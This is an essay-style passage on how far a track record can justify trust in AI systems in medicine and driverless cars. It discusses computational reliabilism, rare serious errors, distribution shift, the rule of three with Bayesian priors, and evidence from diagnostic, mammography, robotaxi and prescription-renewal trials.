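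The objection limits the comparison but does not defeat it, because a trial of one version can still justify using that version on similar patients. London asks for little more than this. Under London's proposal, regulators would approve a system for a named task, as they approve a drug for a named condition. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. Before clinics adopted it, a trial would compare patient outcomes with those under existing care, and clinics would keep auditing its results afterwards. London rejects the demand for explanations, but the proposal involves a far more deliberate search for faults than waiting for a good record to build up in ordinary use.

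### Reliabilism

Reliabilism extends London's point beyond medicine. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. It explains why a child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is in front of her, even if she knows nothing about retinas, because her eyesight is usually reliable. A lucky guess is not justified, because guessing usually gives wrong answers.

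Critics reply that reliability is not enough if the believer has no idea of it. In an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, a man has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. When it leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, his belief still seems irresponsible. A patient who relied on an excellent scan reader that nobody had ever tested would be in much the same position. In practice, then, people need evidence that a process is reliable, and the obvious place to look for it is the process's track record.

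A good record can mislead. A thermometer stuck at 37°C would seem accurate on a thousand healthy people and then miss the first fever. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, therefore treats reliability as a propensity, or tendency, to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up.

### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán asks what justifies a person in believing an algorithm's output, and sets out two rival answers:

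- **Transparency:** someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it really took that path.
- **Computational reliabilism:** a reliable algorithmic system produced the output. Such a system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, because people designed, coded, used and maintained it in line with a range of reliability indicators.

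Reliability indicators are the methods, tests, skills and practices that give reason to think an algorithm is reliable. Under the transparency definition, someone would have to trace how the software got from a woman's mammogram to the result "normal". Durán, who defends computational reliabilism, thinks the woman can be justified in believing the result without such a trace.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in an algorithm. If one program classifies moles and another explains its answers by pointing to a mole's size, shape and colour, somebody has to show that the second program describes the first correctly. The second program may be just as opaque as the first, and using a third to explain it would raise the same problem. Eventually people have to accept some program because it is reliable. The argument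 is weaker where researchers can check an explanation directly by altering the classifier's internal activity.

Durán sorts reliability indicators into three types. One type, technical performance, includes accuracy, how developers gathered their data, how the software handles errors, and how well similar methods have worked before. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, did badly on most of these. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and no independent mechanism stopped the machine when the software failed.

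Scientific practice concerns whether a system properly uses what experts know. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments, drew on established knowledge of diseases, genes and drugs when it identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. In Durán's view, this gave researchers better grounds for believing the result than a mere pattern in data would have.

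The remaining type is the social construction of reliability. Durán mostly uses this name to describe scientists checking one another's results, not a system becoming reliable because enough people agree that it is. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, for example, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The team behind the suggestion largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory work supported the drug's use in other patients.

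A high success rate is therefore necessary on Durán's view but not sufficient. No single indicator guarantees reliability. Durán admits to having no complete account of how to weigh conflicting indicators, so a hospital would have trouble choosing between a product with better test scores and one with better-documented training data.

### A network that sorted faces

Durán's main example of a good score that justified nothing comes from a 2016 study by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network labelled each face "criminal" or "non-criminal" from features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, and Wu and Zhang announced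 a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

The network's score of 0.954 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If you pick one photograph at random from each group, the score is the chance that the network rates the one from the criminal group as more likely to be criminal. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but it doesn't measure the share of faces the network labels correctly, or the chance that someone it labels "criminal" is a criminal.

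The chance that a flagged person is a criminal depends heavily on the proportion of criminals among the people photographed. Suppose that a network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. In a collection with 730 criminals and 1,120 other people, it flags 657 criminals and 112 others, so 85% of those it flags are criminals. In a town with 100 criminals and 9,900 other people, it flags 90 criminals and 990 others, so 8% of those it flags are criminals.

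Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a false result by retraining the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. So the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not necessarily one related to crime. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals' pictures came from the web. They also noted that in the published examples the non-criminals seemed to be smiling faintly while the criminals frowned, so the network may have learned to detect a smile.

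Durán objects more broadly that whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, none of which the network took into account. Developers can also raise a score by choosing convenient data and settings. And a model can predict well while being badly wrong about the world, as Ptolemy's was in placing the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions.

However, a navigator who used Ptolemy's tables to find a planet was right to look where they indicated, but wrong to conclude that the planet went round the Earth. Similarly, doctors who prescribe lithium have good evidence that it works but no settled theory of why. If the lack of a theory were enough to discredit the face-sorting network, it would discredit lithium too.

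A better reason to reject the network is that its tests measured the wrong thing. Trials of lithium measured whether patients got better, whereas Wu and Zhang measured how well a network could reproduce the labels on photographs they had collected, then drew conclusions about which people are criminals. Background knowledge was still useful as a warning. Nobody knows of any reason the curve of a person's mouth should show that they are a criminal, so such a high score should have prompted a search for other differences between the photographs.

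### Humphreys on rare serious errors

Paul Humphreys raised an objection to reliabilism in a 2020 talk, which Durán set out to answer in 2025. A network could pass the right tests and still occasionally make what Humphreys called "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too rare to change its success rate.

Durán illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects from images of their faces. Suppose it identifies 9,999 people correctly and then places an innocent person at a crime scene, so that its success rate drops from 100% to 99.99%. Someone who looks only at the rate has no reason to think less of the program, but Humphreys holds that one mistake of this kind can be enough reason to stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

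The harm a program's mistake can do depends largely on what other evidence is available. Forensic experts often have DNA evidence, which may expose the mistake before it does much harm. Without DNA evidence, the mistake might help convict the wrong person. Similarly, a radiologist working alongside a scan-reading program may catch mistakes that might go unnoticed if the program cleared scans alone.

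Durán also discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software converted a measure of the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit and the guidance unit failed. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The rocket then swerved so sharply that it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

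The software had worked throughout its service on Ariane 4, so Durán counts the failure as a rare serious error. But it was rare only if one counts the flights of both rockets together. Ariane 5's trajectory was bound to push the number past the limit, which it had never exceeded on Ariane 4. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with the new trajectory, so the software had no track record on Ariane 5.

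The facial identification example better illustrates Humphreys's point, which is partly that a success rate treats all mistakes alike. Two scan readers might each make ten mistakes in 1,000 scans, one by recalling ten healthy women for more tests and the other by missing ten cancers. Their success rates would be the same, but patients would care which one read their scans. Reliabilists can easily accept this by counting each kind of mistake separately, as American mammography clinics partly do already.

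The claim that a single mistake should always be decisive is harder to accept. Durán suspects that it demands more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. Most radiologists will at some point miss a tumour that a colleague finds obvious, and their hospitals do not conclude that they cannot read scans. But a sensible hospital does find out how the mistake happened, in case the same fault causes another.

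### Durán's reply

Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If a passing glitch causes a serious error, people have had "epistemic bad luck" and need not change their view of the system. To tell which kind of error occurred, they should run the system at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic.

This test catches repeatable faults but is too lenient about random ones. A fault that occurs at random in one run out of 1,000 will almost always be absent from the next run. It is still a lasting defect, and in a system that reads a million scans a year it would occur about 1,000 times. Some events also cannot be repeated. When a reviewer raised Ariane 5 as an example, Durán answered that its failure was better understood as systematic.

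Durán traces systematic errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator works only in certain conditions. For example, a facial recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its users should then stop trusting it until the masks come off or developers adapt the program, much as people stop relying on their eyesight in fog until it clears.

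An incorrect indicator, such as the score of the network that sorted faces, should never have counted as good evidence. Durán allows people to keep using an indicator until they have access to a better one that would undermine their belief, and they must then revise that belief.

Missing indicators are the most difficult, because nobody has thought of them yet. NarxCare, an American program that assesses whether patients are misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as someone who goes from doctor to doctor for drugs, because her pets' prescriptions were in her name and nobody had allowed for that. Durán would let doctors and scientists scrutinise worrying outputs and, if necessary, overrule the other indicators. He calls this "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology".

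Applying Durán's rules also means returning to inspection, because someone must first find out what caused the error. In the NarxCare case, somebody had to trace the woman's score back to her pets' prescriptions, which is part of the path that the transparency definition requires. Durán acknowledges that such tracing can be difficult with deep learning.

Durán and Jongsma call audits of AI "inherently unviable" if auditing means surveying the code and how it functions. But they also count transparency as a reliability indicator, necessary though not sufficient for establishing that an opaque system is reliable. They object to the idea that someone must follow every step behind an answer before believing it. Their argument still allows for an audit in the broader sense of a deliberate search for faults, and most of Durán's indicators would be hard to confirm without one.

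Computational reliabilism therefore supports the weak audit demand, that somebody competent must have examined the system. This makes it more convincing than a theory that counts only successes, because it can explain what was wrong with the stuck thermometer and the face-sorting network. But it does not support the view that a good track record makes audits unnecessary.

### The reference class problem

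Ariane 5's engineers relied on a record from a different kind of flight. Any use of a track record carries a similar risk, because a record shows performance on a particular kind of case, and each new case belongs to many kinds at once. Philosophers use the term "reference class problem" for the difficulty of choosing which kind to use.

Suppose software that reads breast scans has found 900 of 1,000 cancers, or 90%. It found 752 of the 800 cancers in women without very dense breasts (94%), but only 148 of the 200 in women with very dense breasts (74%). A woman with very dense breasts should give more weight to the 74% than to the 90%. But she is also 43, and her clinic uses an unusual scanner. Only five of the cancers were in women like her in all these respects, and the software found three. This 60% rate matches her case most closely, but it comes from too few women to be reliable.

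There is no general rule for choosing the right group of cases. Stefan Buijsman, quoted by Durán, argues that we need a way to decide which range of cases to measure before we can say how reliable a process is. A reasonable approach is to use the narrowest group that still has plenty of cases and ignore differences that don't matter, such as the day of the week, but this requires knowing which differences matter. Radiologists know that dense tissue can hide a tumour. With a neural network, the important difference might be the make of the scanner, and nobody may suspect it until someone examines the network or deliberately compares its results across scanners. When the cases in use differ from those in the tests, which researchers call distribution shift, the reliability figures from the tests may no longer apply.

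A track record also supports trust only for the question on which it was earned. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in great danger. The philosopher Alex John London defends the network on the grounds that it predicted deaths accurately and should not be used for a different question.

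That defense of the network is fair, but someone still had to notice that there were two questions. Researchers spotted the problem because a simpler program, trained on the same kind of data, had produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The network's accuracy at predicting deaths would not have alerted them. London would guard against such mix-ups by restricting each system to the decisions it has been tested for, but this works only if the people who write the restrictions understand what the data measured.

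A system's reliability can depend as much on where it is used as on what it is asked. Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, seemed to do well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, Durán reports, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. He concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another, though he also mentions reports that IBM had exaggerated the program's abilities. The disagreement with Danish doctors does not prove that the program was wrong, but its American record could not show who was right.

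### MAI-DxO against physicians

London wanted studies to compare AI systems directly with the people who do the same work. Microsoft published a large comparison of this kind in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that play the parts of doctors discussing a case. It begins with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases as the answers come in. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the main results:

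| Cases | Correct diagnoses by MAI-DxO | Correct diagnoses by generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These doctors could consult reference materials. Doctors without them got only 22% of the complex cases right, and the headline's "up to 4 times" fits only that lower figure. MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors with references. The tests it chose would have cost roughly a third to a half as much as the doctors' choices, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

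Much of this record is due to the language model inside the system. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the complex cases with only a short prompt. Microsoft's team of agents added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case, but did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. The same team scored only about 69% with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hospital that bought MAI-DxO and later switched to a different model could not assume that the published results still applied.

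The comparison is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than a generalist working alone at naming the disease in difficult written cases. But hospitals usually pass such cases to specialists or a team, and Microsoft included neither. The journal cases are also unusual ones that doctors use for teaching. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged in an earlier version of the study that these cases include no healthy patients or harmless conditions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*. The results therefore don't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone with little or nothing wrong.

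The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they were also selected. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), all the patients were admitted to hospital and had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. The collection excluded people who went directly to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnoses in 71 cases and corrected 13 of them. If the recorded diagnoses in the unreviewed cases were wrong as often, some correct answers from both doctors and software would have been marked wrong.

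The patients were also simulated, so neither MAI-DxO nor the doctors had to get a clear description of pain from a frightened person. Another program answered their questions from the case file and could make up a plausible result if they ordered a test the real patient had never had. This let the exercise continue, but the invented results may have been tidier than real ones.

Even a correct diagnosis does not settle what to do next. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the program's prediction and believe they were putting the baby's safety first. The MAI-DxO study did not measure whether treatment was safe or how patients fared afterwards.

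Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree to take part will use the system alongside their ordinary care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. This will give it a record with people who may be vague, forgetful or not ill at all. Where the system and the doctors disagree, the researchers will need to follow the patients to find out which was right.

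## How much good behaviour is enough

Suppose MAI-DxO diagnoses its first 20 real patients in Boston without a mistake. That would be encouraging, but a system that misdiagnoses one patient in ten has a 12% chance of doing the same. How many cases people need depends on how low a failure rate they want to establish and what they already know about the system.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in any one case. Its chance of getting a case right is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

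(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, that limit is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the hospital needs over 50% more cases to make the same claim.

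The rule applies to people as well as machines. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a complication cannot rule out a complication rate of nearly 6%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from radiology. A dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve times the old dye's risk. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new dye was at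 least as safe as the old one.

Only cases where the failure could have happened count towards *n*. A scan reader cannot miss a cancer in a healthy woman. British screening services found about eight cancers per 1,000 women in the data analysed in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a clinic would have to screen about 37,000 women to test a reader on 300 cancers.

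### Why a familiar kind of agent needs less evidence

The rule of three does not use anything people knew before the first case. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. A convenient prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), which Winkler and colleagues explain as equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. Each new failure adds 1 to *a*, and each new success adds 1 to *b*. The expected failure rate is always *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

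If doctors get about 2% of cases wrong, a reasonable prior for a newly hired doctor's error rate is Beta(2, 98), as if the hospital had already seen this doctor make 2 mistakes in 100 cases. After 20 cases without a mistake, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 118), and the expected error rate is 2 ÷ 120, or about 1.7%.

For a system we know nothing about, a common choice is the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the same 20 clean cases, it becomes Beta(1, 21), and the expected failure rate is 1 ÷ 22, or about 4.5%.

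| | Expected failure rate at the start | Expected rate after 20 clean cases | Rate it is 95% likely to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor from a familiar profession | 2% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Unfamiliar system | 50% | 4.5% | 13.3% |

The unfamiliar system would need about 75 clean cases to bring its upper bound down to the doctor's. This is a kind of double standard, but it is fair because the hospital applies the same rule to both and knows more about doctors. The difference doesn't depend on whether either of them is transparent.

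The doctor's advantage disappears after about 170 clean cases each. The upper bound on the failure rate is then lower for the unfamiliar system, because the doctor's prior still includes two mistakes. For common failures, then, unfamiliarity justifies extra caution only for a while. For disasters that happen once in a million cases, hardly anyone collects a long enough record, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

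That makes the choice of prior important. The flat prior is open to criticism because, as Winkler and colleagues point out, it gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time, which few people would believe about a product on sale. Other priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give upper bounds from almost zero to 13% after 20 clean cases. The 13% is therefore a cautious convention, and anyone who has good test results for the system should use them instead.

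With the new dye, the prior makes an even bigger difference. If radiologists expect it to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure it is no more than five times as risky, the 167 clean patients give an upper bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But the lower figure is only as reliable as the radiologists' reasons for thinking the two dyes are alike.

Assuming the worst about a system can also be dangerous. James Smith, one of the statisticians who wrote about the dye, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare genetic disorder after the screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. A more realistic rate gave about 5%. Similarly, a clinic that assumes the worst about its scan reader will be too quick to dismiss the reader's warnings.

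### How an AI system could earn a better prior

A hospital can use Beta(2, 98) for a new doctor because other people have recorded the results of many doctors and because, as Hill argues, human minds differ little from one another.

A similar prior for an AI system could be based on the record of systems like it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They also recommend giving credit for simple safety mechanisms that do not depend on machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods even when they cannot verify the neural network. For a scan reader, the equivalent might be a rule that sends every damaged or unusual image to a radiologist.

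Somebody has to examine the system to establish any of this, since its maker could easily exaggerate how closely it resembles a successful older product. An audit can therefore shorten the track record people need before they rely on a system. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much shorter it could be for driverless cars.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

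Real cars would eventually be involved in some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of driving it would take to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%. It would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths, companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling rides to the public. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles might be enough to judge those.

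Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with prior knowledge included. They imagined a company that aimed to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who had some degree of confidence, before any road tests, that it had succeeded. To be cautious, they used the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's opinion. An assessor who was 90% sure needed 69 million miles without a death to conclude that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, while one who was 10% sure needed 476 million. A convincing examination of the design beforehand could save hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

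Google's project became Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same parts of the same five areas. These are the approximate numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
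| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

This is very strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on those streets. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and other researchers can download the data and check the figures. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

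*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types for every driverless operator that reports to regulators. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but it did not measure how often crashes happen.

Even 271 million miles are too few to judge the death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would still fall just short of what Kalra and Paddock required. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

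Its figures also leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, but not necessarily than a sober and attentive one.

Waymo has the best driving record of this kind, but it does not rely on that record alone. It collected these miles by carrying passengers, so someone had to decide that the cars were safe enough before the record existed. Waymo says it tests each new version against set criteria and prepares a written argument, called a safety case, that the version is safe to release. It uses the crash figures afterwards to check that this process works.

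Waymo's success also isn't strong evidence about other driverless cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Anyone who had expected it to be safe because Waymo's cars drive well would have been badly wrong.

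### When the cases change

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ is correct only if the failure rate stays the same, the cases are independent and somebody notices every failure. These conditions often don't hold for AI systems. For example, the failure rate can change when a system is given cases unlike those in its tests (distribution shift).

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues documented such a shift in a study of Google's mammography software. The software gives each scan a score, and a clinic recalls women whose scores exceed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using scans from 2016. In 2023 they ran the software at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care.

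In about the first two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers of the same scans recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. In the earlier test on old scans, the software had recalled 6.5% of women and the readers 5.5%. The software was still about as good as before at giving higher scores to scans with cancer, but the old threshold was wrong for the new scans. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

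There were already signs in the old data that equipment mattered. The software recalled 10.9% of women on one manufacturer's newer scanners, compared with 6.3% on the same manufacturer's older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a commercial product on three devices in Switzerland.

A clinic can cause a shift by updating its X-ray machine, even if it does not change the AI. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found that their settings and software versions differed and changed over time. The audit did not measure how much this affected AI, but it gives clinics good reason to recheck the AI's results after an update.

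### Failures that nobody sees

A clean record is weak evidence if failures often go unnoticed. Suppose that people discover only a fraction *f* of them. The rule of three then limits the rate of discovered failures, *fp*, to 3 ÷ *n*, so the limit on the real failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*fn*)

If people discover only one failure in ten, 300 cases with no known failures support a failure rate below 10%, rather than below 1%. If they never discover failures, a clean record is no evidence about the failure rate.

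Google's mammography software again provides an example. Measured only against cancers that screening had found at the time, it detected 91% of them. But Kelly and Wilson's team followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include their next screening, and counted the cancers that came to light later:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the software on the original scan |
|---|---|---|
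| At the original screening | 876 | about 800 |
| Between screenings | 336 | 84 |
| At the next screening | 789 | about 198 |

With the later cancers included, the software had detected only 54%, and the first human readers had detected 44%. Some of the later cancers had probably been too small to see on the original scan or had not yet formed, so no reader could have found them all. The longer follow-up made the software look much worse in absolute terms, but it also showed that the software was better than the people it might replace. Neither result would have been clear from a record of the original screening alone.

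Some outcomes never come to light. If a bank's software rejects an applicant who would have repaid, the bank never finds out. Nearly everyone the software approved may have repaid, even if it wrongly rejected thousands of others. To find such mistakes, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its software rejects.

### New versions

An update can abruptly change the failure rate, as MAI-DxO's lower score with a weaker language model suggests. But discarding the old record after every update would often be wasteful, because most new versions resemble the old ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record carries over. They imagined a driverless car that had completed the 69 million miles needed by the assessor who was 90% sure of the design, and then received an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further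 miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed.

The new version needs more miles than the original car, even though the assessor knows something about the update, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about its safety. The original needed only 69 million miles because the assessor was already 90% sure that its design had met the safety goal. For the new version, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one, and removing the remaining doubt takes a great many miles. Engineers can avoid much of that driving if they can show exactly what the update changed.

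Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. The company points out that splitting them into smaller groups would make the statistics less certain, and that recent miles count for more because it now drives so many. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the combined figures would be slow to show that the latest version was worse than the one before.

### The same mistake at every site

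A thousand radiologists who each make occasional mistakes will mostly make different ones. If a thousand clinics use the same software, a fault in it can cause the same mistake in all of them. At the two London services, which had 12 screening sites between them, the same outdated threshold produced far too many recalls in the same weeks. The second service's results, good or bad, would not have been independent evidence about the software.

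Shared faults also make a failure-free trial weaker evidence. Suppose software reads 30,000 scans at 12 sites without a failure. If failures strike scans at random, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if failures depend on something about the site, such as its scanner settings, the clinic managers effectively have only 12 cases. Setting (1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05 then gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of sites where the software fails. If it failed badly at one site in five, a trial of this size would still have about a 7% chance of missing the problem.

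One advantage of using the same product everywhere is that engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once. In London, the researchers noticed the high recall rates and changed the threshold after about two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain a thousand radiologists. But this works only if someone collects and compares results from different sites. Kelly and Wilson's team also warn that recall rates vary so much from week to week that a gradual change is hard to spot.

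### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography avoided several of these problems. It enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

Because the researchers randomly assigned women to AI support or ordinary double reading, a change in the scanners or the patients would have affected both groups about equally. They also waited to count interval cancers, so a missed tumour could count against the AI even if everyone had thought the scan was normal.

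Earlier reports from the trial had shown that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and that screening with it found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Those results left open whether it was also missing dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the answer in *The Lancet*:

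| | With AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it led to less than 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial showed that the AI met this standard, but not that it reduces interval cancers. Even with so many women, the comparison depended on only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

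The evidence that screening with AI support found a larger share of the cancers was stronger. Gommers and colleagues saw the same pattern across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The group with AI support also had fewer large or invasive interval cancers, though the researchers did not test these differences statistically.

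This is good evidence for using the same AI in the same way in similar clinics. A hospital with different scanners or a newer version of the AI would need to check that the results still apply, but it could start with a much better prior than the flat one.

### Utah's prescription pilot

A trial like MASAI takes years. An alternative is to release a system in stages, with people checking every decision at first and fewer as its record grows. Utah began doing this in January 2026 with prescription-renewal software from Doctronic. State and federal law do not normally allow AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

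Patients answer questions about their health, and the software either renews a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a doctor. It can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from handling controlled substances or changing anyone's treatment. The company started with 191 common drugs and left out injections.

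Descriptions of the stages differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors check decisions for the first 250 patients before they take effect, and decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second stage involves checking a 10% sample of cases.

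By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error put a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. If doctors check 250 prescriptions in each drug class and find no errors, that bound applies separately to blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and every other class. But if they check only 250 patients in all, they may see just one or two patients for some drugs and none for others, so they could easily miss a fault that affects a single drug.

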